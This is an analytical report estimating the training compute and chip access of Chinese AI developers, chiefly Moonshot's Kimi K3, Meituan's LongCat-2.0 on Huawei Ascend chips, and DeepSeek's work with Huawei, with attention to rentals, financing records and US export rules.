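That is about the same as DeepSeek-V3. At 25% utilisation, it would take 3.6 million H800-hours, or 74 days on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. At $2 an hour, that would cost $7.3 million, or 3% of Zhipu's estimated research computing for the first half of 2026.

Zhipu's larger models will have taken more of the budget than Flash, its cheap model. Even so, Flash's 3% share shows that the average number of rented chips is a poor guide to the size of a training cluster.

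Money is unlikely to limit either company's compute now. In July 2026 Zhipu raised 27.2 billion yuan by selling new shares, almost 13 times its research spending in the previous six months, and MiniMax raised about HK$16 billion ($2 billion) from shares and convertible bonds. How much compute they can add with this money will depend on how many chips suppliers have available to rent.

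## Tracing rented clusters in China and abroad

Moonshot has published no financial accounts, so its computing power can't yet be estimated by dividing its computing bill by a rental price. It also appears to rent much of its computing power, which makes its clusters harder to trace than DeepSeek's. One company may own the servers, a bank may have a claim on them, and another company may run the building, while the developer's name appears only in a rental contract. The evidence on Moonshot comes from its technical papers, anonymous accounts of its deals, a White House official and loan documents.

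### What Moonshot's papers show

Moonshot trained K2 on H800s in servers with eight GPUs, 2 TB of main memory and eight 400-gigabit network connections, according to *Kimi K2*. Each GPU therefore had as much network capacity as one in the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3.

Its successor also ran on H800s with eight 400-gigabit connections per server. As *Kimi K2.5* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) explains, Moonshot took a nearly finished version of K2 and trained it on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images:

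6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion = 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP

That is almost as much as K2 took. The run would last 59 days on 2,300 H800s at 25% utilisation, the middle guess for K2. Moonshot says training with images ran at 90% of the efficiency of training on text alone, which would lengthen the run to 65 days. Neither model needed more than a few thousand chips.

The K2.5 paper also contains some hints about who owns the machines. It mentions H800 "clusters", while the K2 paper mentions one cluster. Moonshot stores its image and video data with "cloud providers", and its data platform copies files between clouds, so it probably deals with at least two cloud companies. However, a company can store data with one provider and rent GPUs from another. Moonshot's training software can adapt to a changing number of servers, which would also suit a company that rents them. Neither paper names a provider or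 a city in its description of the hardware.

Moonshot has given conflicting accounts of its network. According to both papers, the servers are connected by RoCE, which lets one server read and write another's memory over Ethernet. In a public answer in 2025, the company said its H800s used InfiniBand, a different kind of network that does the same job but needs its own switches. Moonshot may have had clusters of both kinds, which would be natural for a company renting from several suppliers, or whoever answered may have used "InfiniBand" loosely because it is the more familiar name. The discrepancy doesn't affect any estimate of the number of chips, but it is a reason not to treat "the Moonshot cluster" as a single installation.

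### How much computing Kimi K3 needed

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. The abstract of its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), doesn't mention the number of training tokens, the number of chips or the cluster.

An estimate therefore has to assume a number of tokens. A reasonable guess is 35 trillion, since K2 and K2.5 together used 30.5 trillion and DeepSeek used 33 trillion for V4-Pro. Then:

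6 × 104 billion × 35 trillion = 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

That is about seven times K2's total and more than twice V4-Pro's. The 2,048 H800s that trained V3 would take almost a year to do this much computation at 35% utilisation. Moonshot would have needed about 8,100 H800s to finish in 90 days at the same utilisation, or about 17,000 to finish in 60 days at 25%. K3 is the first Kimi model whose published size suggests a cluster of around 10,000 fast chips. If Moonshot used 20 trillion tokens instead, all these figures fall by 43%.

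Moonshot says K3 has about 2.5 times K2's "overall scaling efficiency", meaning it gets more ability from the same amount of computing. The gain doesn't reduce the number of operations per token, so dividing the total by 2.5 would be a mistake.

The total also leaves out Moonshot's extensive post-training. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot trained nine "teacher" models, covering three subject areas at three levels of reasoning effort, then trained a single model to imitate all of them. It also created 51.2 million sandboxes, small virtual computers in which a model can try out actions, for training and evaluation. Sandboxes run mostly on ordinary processors, but the models that act in them need accelerators.

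### The Alibaba deal

Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had an agreement with Alibaba to use about 20,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, according to a Reuters article by Rooprai dated 31 July 2026. Bloomberg's sources, unnamed people familiar with the matter, described the chips as a key portion of the computing power behind the Kimi models, which implies that Moonshot had other chips too. Alibaba is one of Moonshot's largest investors and reportedly expects the companies it invests in to use its cloud.

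Alibaba's spokesperson told Reuters that "the alleged supply of H200 chips to Moonshot from us is completely groundless". The Next Web noted that Alibaba didn't deny the 20,000-chip arrangement and declined to say which chips it involved. Several of Bloomberg's sources had said they were H200s.

The type of chip matters more here than the exact number. The table shows how long 20,000 Hoppers would take to pre-train K3 on 35 trillion tokens.

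| Type of chip | H100-equivalents | Days at 35% utilisation | Days at 25% | Days at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H800 or H200 | 20,000 | 37 | 51 | 85 |
| H20 | 3,000 | 244 | 342 | 569 |

With any of the faster chips, the Alibaba cluster alone could have trained K3 in five to twelve weeks. With H20s, training would have taken at least eight months, and the chips would have been far more useful for serving users than for training.

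If the cluster is in mainland China, H200s are the hardest chips to reconcile with the dates. The first H200s under Chinese import licences arrived in August 2026, a month after Moonshot released K3. But The Next Web reports that the location of the chips is unclear, and they could be in another country, where a Chinese company could lawfully rent them at the time. Moonshot certainly had access to some H200s, because its launch post describes a test in which K3 and other models had to speed up programs on an H200 and on another vendor's chip. That test could have used very few chips, so it doesn't establish what Alibaba supplied.

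If the chips were H800s, that would be consistent with both Alibaba's denial and Moonshot's papers. Nvidia could sell H800s to Alibaba until October 2023, and Moonshot had already trained two models on them. Bloomberg's sources would then have been right about the deal but wrong about the chip model, an easy mistake because the H800 and H200 have the same arithmetic speed.

H20s would also be consistent with the denial. Moonshot relies on them for inference, according to *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, a Tom's Hardware article relaying a report by The Information. The cluster could also contain a mix of chips. Alibaba could resolve most of this uncertainty by naming the chip.

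The deal is fairly well supported, because Alibaba could have denied it but denied only a detail. The size is also plausible, because it falls within the range estimated above for MiniMax and Zhipu in the first half of 2026. At $1.50 to $3.00 an hour each, 20,000 H800s would cost $263 million to $526 million a year.

The claim that Moonshot trained K3 on these chips has less support. The Next Web states it as fact, but Reuters, summarizing the same Bloomberg report, says only that the chips were used for the Kimi models in general. The chips may not even form a single cluster, since an agreement for 20,000 could cover several sites. Some may also have been serving users. Moonshot was so short of capacity after the launch that it stopped accepting new subscriptions.

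Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong in early 2027, and its prospectus may resolve some of this. If Alibaba's stake is big enough to trigger the disclosure rule that applied to MiniMax, the prospectus should show what Moonshot pays Alibaba each year. Until then, anyone adding up Chinese fleets risks counting these chips under both Moonshot and Alibaba.

### Did Moonshot train K3 on Blackwell chips?

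Two sources claim that it did, and their accounts differ in the details.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the first claim in a post on X. Stan (2026), in *White House*, quotes him as saying that Moonshot "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", and that the purpose was "likely" training. Kratsios didn't say where Moonshot acquired the servers, and accessing chips in Thailand could simply mean renting them. The difference between buying and renting mattered legally in July 2026, because US rules barred the sale of these chips to Chinese companies but generally allowed those companies to rent chips abroad.

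Kratsios's "likely" also applies to the use of the chips for training, which matters most here. He didn't say how many chips there were. He presumably had access to intelligence, but an outsider can't tell whether he was relying on shipping records, an informant or industry rumors that journalists also hear.

A person familiar with Moonshot told Bloomberg that the company had a channel for using Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia, but didn't say whether Moonshot rented or bought them, The Next Web reports. This supports the claim about access but doesn't confirm or refute the claim about acquiring servers.

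The Information made the second claim. Citing three people with knowledge of the matter, it reported that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells. As Tom's Hardware relays the report, the Blackwells belonged to two Chinese firms and were in their data centres. Neither firm had enough for K3, so Moonshot had to join eight-chip servers across data centres.

The Information presented its reporting as confirming part of Kratsios's statement. The reporting supports him on Blackwells in general, but the hardware it describes sounds different from his. Nvidia mostly sells the GB300 in racks of 72 chips, whereas the usual eight-chip Blackwell server combines B200s or B300s with ordinary processors. Either Moonshot used both kinds, or one of the sources named the hardware carelessly.

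Pre-training a model across several data centres is possible but demanding. In the simplest arrangement, each site trains its own copy of the model, and the sites exchange gradients after every step. K3's gradients come to 5.6 TB at two bytes per parameter. A link carrying 1 terabit a second would take 45 seconds to send them one way, while a whole training step for V3 took only 20 seconds. Moonshot would have needed either several such links, which are realistic between neighbouring buildings or within one city, or a method that exchanges data less often. Tom's Hardware doesn't say how far apart the data centres were.

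The number of chips is a bigger difficulty. At 25% to 35% utilisation, pre-training K3 in 60 days would take 5,300 to 7,500 B300s, or at least 670 eight-chip servers. At the mainland asking prices Reuters found in November 2026, those servers would cost over 13 billion yuan ($2 billion). In the leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder says that spending 20 billion yuan on chips in a year would be outstanding. Two firms could conceivably have owned that many chips between them, but Nvidia could not lawfully sell them in China, so it would be a remarkable concentration.

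Post-training would have been much easier to divide up. Moonshot trained K3 to work with 4-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onwards. In that format the model takes up about 1.4 TB, so a single server with eight B300s, which have 2.3 TB of memory between them, can hold a copy and generate answers for reinforcement learning without constant contact with other servers. Blackwell chips also handle 4-bit numbers directly. If The Information's sources were including post-training when they said "trained", their account could be true with far fewer chips and much slower connections.

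The Blackwell reports also bear on which chips Alibaba supplied. If Alibaba supplied 20,000 fast Hoppers and Moonshot could use most of them for one run, Moonshot had little need to join scarce Blackwell servers in different data centres. If Alibaba supplied H20s, Moonshot needed other chips for pre-training, and Blackwells would be an obvious candidate. Or Moonshot may have pre-trained K3 on Alibaba's Hoppers and done much of the post-training on Blackwells. Together, the anonymous sources make it likely that Moonshot used some Blackwells for K3, but they don't show that it used thousands or that the main pre-training run depended on them.

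### The Qingyang servers

The most specific evidence that Moonshot has access to Blackwell chips inside China comes from financing documents that Bloomberg saw. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) summarises the documents, which describe a 432 million yuan ($64.8 million) deal signed in August 2026. Under the deal, Moonshot rents 32 Super Micro servers with B300 chips in Qingyang, a city in western China and a national computing hub.

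The servers belong to Lingmeixin, a Beijing company that describes itself on its website as a distributor of DJI drones. It borrowed 200 million yuan from Beijing Zhongguancun Bank to buy them, and pledged the servers and its contract with Moonshot as security.

Moonshot disputes the documents, saying it has no business relationship with the owner and did not take part in or approve the financing. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. Nvidia said the firms involved were not its customers and that it gave them no support, and Super Micro said it did no business with them. Neither statement shows whether the servers are in Qingyang. Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had obtained a US export licence.

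A loan document is better evidence than a rumour, because a bank has money at stake and reason to check its security. But the contract with Moonshot was part of that security, and having a famous AI company as a customer makes it easier to get a loan, so Lingmeixin had a motive to overstate Moonshot's role. Moonshot also had a motive to deny any role, because it had a listing ahead and the White House was already accusing it of breaking export rules. Its name may have been removed to correct an error or to hide a real deal. Moonshot may also have rented the servers through another company without dealing directly with Lingmeixin, although its denial covers more than direct dealings.

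Bloomberg estimated that the rental price was about 4.5 times the going rate in the United States. It comes to 13.5 million yuan per server, while sellers on the mainland were asking more than 20 million for a Blackwell server in November. An owner who had paid anything like that would need to charge a very high rent to recover the cost. The hourly price depends on the length of the contract, which Stan doesn't give. Assuming nonstop use, it would be $29 per chip-hour over one year or $9.60 over three.

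The deal is small, whoever is right about the customer. The 32 eight-chip servers hold 256 B300s, equivalent to about 590 H100s. That is 3% of the Alibaba cluster if Alibaba supplied fast Hoppers. Pre-training K3 on these servers alone would take more than three years at 35% utilisation. Moonshot also can't have trained K3 on them under this contract, which dates from the month after the launch.

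The 256 chips would be useful for other work. Moonshot recommends running K3 on groups of 64 or more accelerators with fast connections between them, so there would be enough chips for four such groups, or for experiments and some reinforcement learning. The documents are mainly evidence that Blackwell servers were for rent in a Chinese hub, and much weaker evidence about where frontier models are trained.

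### What financing records can prove

In November 2026 Reuters examined a larger set of records from Shanghai, held in a credit registry run by China's central bank. The registry tracks equipment that companies have pledged or otherwise used to secure financing. China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026) reports that the servers in these records belonged to companies linked to the family and associates of Alice Huang, who used to control the Singapore company Megaspeed. US authorities have investigated whether Megaspeed helped Chinese customers obtain restricted chips, which it denies.

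One of the companies, Century Litong, rents out high-powered servers. Between May and December 2024 it signed five leasing agreements for up to 512 servers worth 1.42 billion yuan ($200 million). Four of the agreements placed the equipment at a computing centre in Shanghai's Songjiang district.

The records don't name the chips, but those in one entry were very probably fast Hoppers (H100s, H800s or H200s). The entry lists 128 servers with eight graphics processors each, 1,024 in all, and computing power of "989 PFLOPs". A PFLOP here is 1,000 TFLOPS, so each chip would have 966 TFLOPS, close to the 16-bit peak of 989 for those three models. The clerk may have multiplied roughly, or copied the speed of one chip into the field for the total. By the same calculation, 1,024 H20s would have about 152 PFLOPs and 1,024 B300s about 2,300. The entry isn't enough to tell a lawfully sold H800 from a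 banned H100. Even a lease signed in 2024 may cover servers that arrived before H800 sales ended.

A separate inventory at the site lists more than 10,000 of Nvidia's ConnectX-7 network cards. With one card per GPU, as in Moonshot's and DeepSeek's H800 clusters, that would be enough for about 10,000 GPUs, while 512 eight-chip servers hold only 4,096. The site may therefore have been much larger than the leases suggest. But some of the cards may have been spares or stock for other sites, and the count doesn't show that they were all connected in one network.

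Adding up the values in the registry is also risky. The registry lists property that secures loans, and the same servers can appear again when an owner refinances them. The $270 million total therefore doesn't measure how much the companies bought.

The records also don't show who used the servers. Nothing in them shows that Tencent bought, rented or operated the machines, although it holds about 10% of Century Huatong, the gaming company that developed the Shanghai complex, and in 2020 announced a partnership with the district government to build an AI centre there. Tencent says it never owned or operated the site and that others had used its name without permission. In the Qingyang case, a document named the user, but the user rejected it. Financing records are good evidence of who owns a site, who lent the money and where it is. To learn which developer trained there, an investigator would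 need the rental contract, payments from the developer or records of the jobs that ran on the machines.

### Chips abroad

Chinese developers also rent chips outside China. Besides the reported GB300s in Thailand, Moonshot arranged a $150 million deal to access Blackwells through a data centre in Indonesia. The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that Moonshot dropped the deal after the United States announced a rule against such access in November 2026.

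The $150 million gives only a vague idea of the number of chips. If a B300 costs as much per unit of arithmetic as an H800 at $2 an hour, it rents for about $4.60 an hour, and $150 million would rent 3,700 for a year. At 25% utilisation, those chips could pre-train a model like K3 in about four months. At the price per chip in the Qingyang documents, the same money would rent fewer than 600, for however long that contract lasts. Moonshot never got the chips under this deal, so they don't belong in a count of its fleet.

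The evidence for Europe is weaker still. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, reported on 6 November that the company was looking for remote access to Nvidia chips through neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. Moonshot was mostly interested in capacity for inference but also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. These inquiries don't show that Moonshot rented a cluster. Its interest in inference fits the shortage that had forced it to turn away subscribers.

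These approaches suggest that Moonshot didn't have enough fast chips in China. The Information adds that Moonshot was already planning K4, a significantly larger model than K3, and needed more Blackwells for it. If K4 had twice K3's active parameters and the same number of training tokens, training it on 20,000 fast Hoppers would take 73 days at 35% utilisation or 102 days at 25%. That is slow but possible, so Moonshot may have wanted Blackwells partly to train K4 faster and partly to leave its Hoppers free for users and experiments.

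The large platforms went abroad earlier. The Financial Times reported in late 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in data centres in Southeast Asia, and that Tencent had gained access to Nvidia Blackwell chips in Japan. These arrangements are plausible, since the companies have subsidiaries, cloud customers and users abroad. But a large foreign lease doesn't prove that a company trained its main model there, because it may need the chips to serve those customers and users. ByteDance, for example, could use many thousands of chips for its apps outside China.

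Most of the H200s that the United States approved for ByteDance and Tencent also had to stay outside the mainland. An estimate that counts only chips on Chinese soil could therefore miss much of the computing power these companies can use for training. Counting each company's whole fleet would include those chips, but it would overstate how much computing power China could still use if foreign governments cut off access.

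### The US rule on remote access

Until November 2026, US export controls covered the sale of restricted chips to Chinese companies but generally not the rental of chips that stayed in another country. Congress had considered closing this gap with the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would treat remote access as an export. The government then issued a rule, in force since 19 November, that restricts Chinese companies' access to "significant" amounts of advanced computing power abroad. Its terms may still change because it is an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has responded to public comments.

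Moonshot dropped the Indonesian deal, a $150 million rental of Blackwells, in the week of the announcement, so it or its supplier evidently expected the rule to cover the rental. The rule probably also ended the European enquiries, at least for training clusters, although none of the companies has said so.

The rule has less effect on chips already in China. Moonshot can keep renting Alibaba's 20,000 Hoppers if they are on the mainland, but the rule could take away a key portion of its computing power if they are abroad. Their location is unknown, and this is one of the most important gaps in the evidence. Older export rules already prohibited unlicensed sales of B300s to China, so the new rule adds little in a case like Qingyang.

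Tom's Hardware pointed out in July that it was also unclear how the United States would enforce the bill's restriction in other jurisdictions. A data-centre owner in Indonesia or Thailand may not know who is behind a customer's company. But the owner probably wants to keep buying from Nvidia, which is a strong reason to be careful.

The rule will also make foreign clusters harder to study. Before 19 November, a Chinese developer could rent Blackwells in Thailand without necessarily breaking US law, and the people involved had less to fear from confirming it. Now confirming such a rental may amount to accusing someone of breaking that law, so suppliers and developers have more reason to keep quiet.

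## Judging a claim that a model was trained on Chinese-made chips

Nvidia has stopped shipping Hoppers to China and a US rule now restricts renting chips abroad, so Chinese developers have good reason to train on Chinese accelerators. Several reportedly do already. But headlines use "trained" both for a complete pre-training run on 50,000 chips and for some fine-tuning on 1,000. A few questions help to tell a strong claim from a weak one:

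- Was it pre-training, post-training or only inference? Pre-training is the hardest to move to new hardware, because thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks.
- Which model was it? If the developer has published the model's size and number of training tokens, anyone can estimate the compute.
- How many chips were there, and what counts as one? A Huawei 910C contains two dies (separate pieces of silicon), and some engineers count each die as an accelerator.
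- How long did the run take, and at what utilisation? With the number of chips, these figures show whether the work fits the hardware.
- Who says so? The developer knows what it used, while a chip maker or a local government may know only part of the story.

A chip described as "Chinese-made" may also contain parts made outside mainland China. Epoch AI cites a teardown of Huawei's 910C that found processor dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. "Domestic chips" may also refer to chips from companies other than Huawei. Cunningham puts 2025 shipments by Cambricon, another Chinese designer, at 142,000 accelerators.

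### Meituan's LongCat-2.0

Meituan announced LongCat-2.0 on 30 June 2026. Its model card, *LongCat-2.0*, says that the full training run and large-scale deployment took place on "AI ASIC superpods". An ASIC is a chip designed for one kind of work, and a superpod is a large group of servers with especially fast connections. This is a strong kind of claim because it covers pre-training and names the model.

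The model activates between 33 billion and 56 billion parameters depending on the token, 48 billion on average, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion = 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

That is about as much as DeepSeek's V4-Pro needed and three times as much as V3.

The model card doesn't name the chip or give the number of chips, the training time or the utilisation, but other sources report some of these details. The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* attributes a figure of 50,000 chips to a company statement. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a browser maker's summary of Meituan's engineering post, gives "more than 50,000" chips and "more than a month", but Tabbit says it could not recheck the original. An April report from the Chinese outlet Jiemian, reposted by GMT8 Press, had already put the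 number at 50,000 to 60,000, citing unnamed insiders. Those insiders may have got the number from the same company documents, so the report is weak corroboration.

The utilisation figure is less certain. xyzlabs, in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, cites a Chinese article that says Meituan achieved over 30%, a 1.5-fold improvement. Cunningham says Meituan did not disclose its utilisation, and he attributes the 1.5-fold improvement to Huawei. He assumes 30%, based on Huawei's result for its own Pangu Ultra model on about 6,000 Ascend chips.

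**Do the numbers fit?** If the chips were Ascend 910Bs, with a peak speed of 400 TFLOPS, each would do 1.04 × 10^19 operations a day at 30% utilisation. The training run would then take about 970,000 chip-days without interruptions. Cunningham estimates 1.7 million chip-days after allowing for failures, restarts and communication delays. That would take 34 days on 50,000 chips.

The estimated length of the run depends heavily on the allowance for lost time. Cunningham considers a range in which the cluster makes progress 40% to 75% of the time, which would put the run at 26 to 49 days. Meituan's "more than a month" is within that range. A version of the model card from before Meituan released the weights mentions "millions of accelerator-hours", which seems to be an understatement, since 50,000 chips use 36 million accelerator-hours in 30 days.

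So the claim is feasible, but the arithmetic doesn't show which chips were used, because about 10,000 H800s running at 35% could also have trained the model in 34 days. The evidence for Chinese chips has to come from the engineering details.

**Which chip did Meituan use?** Meituan said memory was its main bottleneck because each chip had far less than the 80 GB on an H800, according to TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM*. Cunningham concludes that this rules out the 910C, which has 128 GB, and suggests Meituan used the 910B or a similar chip with 64 GB.

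Meituan's statement about memory would also fit the 910C if Meituan counted each die as a separate chip. *SMC-AI* (2026), a paper on simulating atoms with Ascend chips, lists 64 GB for each of the 910C's two dies. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), engineers at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute give the memory of "each Ascend 910C NPU" as 64 GB, so they were evidently counting dies.

Other details fit the 910C better. Meituan grouped its chips into superpods of up to 48 machines, with RoCE connections between them, according to i-SCOOP's *LongCat 2.0 by Meituan pushes trillion-parameter models onto Chinese chips*. Huawei's CloudMatrix384 system also has 48 servers, each with eight 910Cs, according to *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025). Tabbit notes that Meituan's post also acknowledges HCCL, Huawei's software for communication between chips. Huawei is therefore the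 likely supplier, though The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* notes that Meituan never named one.

Fifty thousand 910Bs have almost the same rated speed as 25,000 910Cs (50,000 dies), equal to about 20,000 H100s. But if Meituan had 50,000 whole 910Cs, the cluster was twice as powerful and could have finished training in 10 days at 30% utilisation. Because the run reportedly took more than a month, the cluster would have made no progress for over two-thirds of that time. That is hard to believe, since Meituan says the run never had to return to an earlier saved version. Fifty thousand 910Bs or 910C dies fit the reported duration better.

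Meituan describes in detail how it coped with the hardware, which makes its claim to have trained on Chinese-made chips more believable. It divided the work in six ways, including a new method for spreading a 135-billion-parameter table of word patterns over many chips. It moved data out of accelerator memory when space ran out, and it checked for random memory errors that could spoil the training unnoticed. A company that had trained on Nvidia chips would have had less need for some of these measures. Supply is no obstacle either, since Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend units in 2025.

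Nobody outside Meituan has confirmed the hardware, and the company would benefit in China from having succeeded without Nvidia. Outsiders can confirm the model's size from the released weights, but not which chips trained it. The claim covers only the final training run and deployment, so it doesn't establish which chips Meituan used for earlier experiments.

I still think LongCat-2.0 probably shows that a Chinese developer can pre-train a very large model on Chinese accelerators. It is weaker evidence that Chinese developers can build their best models without Nvidia chips. Meituan reports that LongCat matches leading American models on some coding tests, but Cunningham finds that third-party benchmarks place it near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models.

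### Zhipu's gigawatt data centre

Most of the evidence about Zhipu concerns capacity. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, relays a July report that the company had finished building a 1-gigawatt site with only Chinese chips, had switched on part of it and was running several clusters of 10,000 chips.

The site's one-gigawatt power figure is weak evidence of how many chips are running. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Ascends in CloudMatrix384 systems draw about 23 megawatts, or 1.4 kilowatts each. At that rate, a gigawatt would power about 700,000 of them, close to Huawei's entire output for 2025. Five clusters of 10,000 chips would need only about 72 megawatts, 7% of the total, and the 100,000 Chinese-made chips on which Zhipu reports running inference would need about 144 megawatts. The gigawatt is more likely the site's planned or maximum capacity than its current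 use.

Zhipu's accounts also cast doubt on whether it owns most of the hardware. Its capital spending from 2024 to June 2026 was about 930 million yuan, or some $130 million. At the price Epoch AI assumes for an Ascend 950DT, about $20,000, that would buy 6,600 chips, fewer than one of the reported clusters contains. Zhipu's 27.2 billion yuan share sale came in July, too late to have paid for a site that was already finished. Leasing from another owner would fit the accounts much better, including the large prepayments for computing services. The site's location and legal owner, which can't be determined from a power figure, also matter for deciding whether it belongs to the state network.

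A 10,000-chip cluster could do serious pre-training. GLM-5.3-Flash took about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the assumptions that give 34 days for LongCat, 10,000 910B-class chips could do that in about 55 days. But Zhipu released the model in August, so if the new site started up only in July, most of the pre-training must have happened elsewhere. The site can't have trained earlier GLM models. Zhipu's 100,000-chip figure is for inference, so it isn't evidence about training. A claim would have to specify the model, the training stage and the cluster to show that Zhipu trained a particular GLM model on Ascends, as Meituan's claim largely does for its own model.

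### DeepSeek's work with Huawei

DeepSeek's first reported attempt to train a major model on Ascend chips failed. Epoch AI writes that Huawei sent engineers to help with R2, the planned successor to R1, but the teams could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI blames Huawei's software, which is much less mature than Nvidia's. The failure in 2025 is consistent with Meituan's success in 2026, because Meituan seems to have designed its model around the hardware, and Huawei's software had another year to improve.

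When DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, it said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 systems would support it. Neither statement is about pre-training. According to Cunningham, Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of V4's training. That could mean generating answers for reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek could still have pre-trained V4 on Nvidia chips.

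In June 2026 the Shenzhen government said that a cluster of about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs had carried out full-parameter post-training of DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Full-parameter training can change every parameter, whereas methods that need less computing power adjust only a small part of a model.

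With 128 TB in total, 1,000 910Cs have enough memory to train V4-Pro, which needs about 26 TB with a standard method that takes 16 bytes per parameter. But repeating V4-Pro's pre-training on them would take about 410 days, even at the best utilisation in *SLAI T-Rex*.

*SLAI T-Rex* probably describes the same project, since the city, chip, model and type of training match. The engineers taught the V4 models to solve problems in operations research, such as scheduling and transport planning. They used 10,000 examples for fine-tuning and drew on a pool of about 100,000 specialist samples for further training. Even at 10,000 tokens each, the two sets together would contain about 1.1 billion tokens, compared with the 33 trillion in V4's pre-training.

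The paper's measurements are more useful. With openly available training settings, V4-Pro reached only 11.67% utilisation. Communication took up 52% of the chips' working time, and a single training step ran more than 200,000 small programs, many of which spent most of their time moving data. The engineers split individual layers over fewer chips, moved some of the numbers used to update the parameters into the servers' main memory between updates, merged small programs and used an AI agent to rewrite slow ones. Utilisation rose to 34.22%, about what DeepSeek achieved with V3 on H800s.

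A well-tuned 910C cluster can reach about the same share of its rated speed as an Nvidia one, at least at this scale. Without the tuning, a developer would need nearly three times as many chips for the same work.

In the leaked transcript, which may contain errors, Liang equates the 16,000 Ascend 950s Huawei allocated to DeepSeek with about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwells. He also thinks a frontier run needs 50,000 GB300s. At that rate, the run would take 200,000 Ascend 950s, more than twelve times DeepSeek's allocation.

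Cunningham finds the 16,000 chips well suited to serving users. He estimates that they could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day running V4-Pro, or 11 to 17 trillion if they mostly ran the smaller V4-Flash. He puts demand for DeepSeek's paid services at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. The allocation could therefore handle much of DeepSeek's inference and free its Nvidia chips for training, which would be an important contribution even if no Ascend chip were ever used in pre-training.

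### How many Ascends equal one Blackwell?

Liang's four-to-one rate is reasonable for some purposes and misleading for others. The table compares Ascend chips with a GB300 in the inference and training rows and with a B300 in the others.

| Basis of comparison | Ascend chip | Ascends per Nvidia chip |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 950DT | 2 |
| Memory bandwidth | 950PR | 5 |
| Peak 16-bit speed | 910C | 2.8 |
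| Peak 16-bit speed | 950DT (top version) | 4.1 |
| Peak 4-bit speed | 950DT | 6.75 |
| Inference, Cunningham's model | 950DT | 2.9–3.3 |
| Large training runs, Cunningham's model | 910C or 950DT | 8–10 |

Huawei's 950PR and 950DT use the same processor, but the PR has slower memory. Huawei was mass-producing the PR by early 2026, well before the DT. A claim that mentions only "950s" could refer to either chip, so it's quite uncertain how many of them would match another chip's inference performance.

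A benchmark gives some support to Liang's rate for inference. With settings that favoured Nvidia, a rack of 72 GB300s processed 79 billion tokens a day. At that speed, 4,000 GB300s would process 4.4 trillion a day, which is within Cunningham's range for 16,000 Ascends running V4-Pro. Cunningham's broader estimate is three to five Ascends per Nvidia chip. Inference suits Huawei's chips because it depends heavily on memory bandwidth, where the 950DT is only half as fast.

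Training depends more on arithmetic speed, which varies with the number format. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), the 910C has no dedicated support for the 8-bit floating-point numbers that DeepSeek trains with. Nvidia's chips double their speed with that format, so for a developer using DeepSeek's methods, a B300 would be about six times as fast as a 910C, rather than about three times. The 950DT does not have this problem.

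Huawei's network is better than Nvidia's in some ways and worse in others. CloudMatrix384 gives each of its 384 chips a 400 GB/s connection to the others. Nvidia's GB300 racks offer 900 GB/s, but only among 72 chips, and the speed falls to 100 GB/s beyond the rack. Huawei's larger group helps with mixture-of-experts models, whose experts are spread across many chips. In the Shenzhen tests, traffic between experts made up only 14.5% of communication time. But a developer needs several times as many Ascends for the same job, which means more communication overall. Huawei's planned systems of up to 8,192 chips also can't give every pair of chips full speed at once.

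More chips also mean more failures. High-Flyer's cluster of 10,000 A100 GPUs had about 1.6 serious faults a day. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 50,000 would have about one every three hours, and each could interrupt the whole training run.

Cunningham's training rate of eight to ten combines these effects. He estimates that 50,000 950DTs would take 49 days to pre-train a model like Kimi K3, while 50,000 GB300s could "theoretically" do it in about five. The GB300's rated 16-bit speed is 4.6 times higher, so the remaining factor of about two must come mostly from lower utilisation and lost time on the 950DTs. This factor is the least certain part of the estimate. If the five days assume fewer interruptions than the 49, the comparison is unfair to Huawei. The 34% utilisation in Shenzhen also suggests that good engineering can narrow this gap.

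LongCat's training run provides a rough check. Its 50,000 chips had the same combined rated speed as 20,000 H800s, but about 10,000 H800s at V3's utilisation could have done the work in the same 34 days. The Chinese cluster therefore delivered about half of what its rated speed would suggest, a penalty similar to Cunningham's. This estimate relies on Meituan's approximate figure for the run's duration and assumes that DeepSeek's efficiency would hold on a cluster five times the size of V3's.

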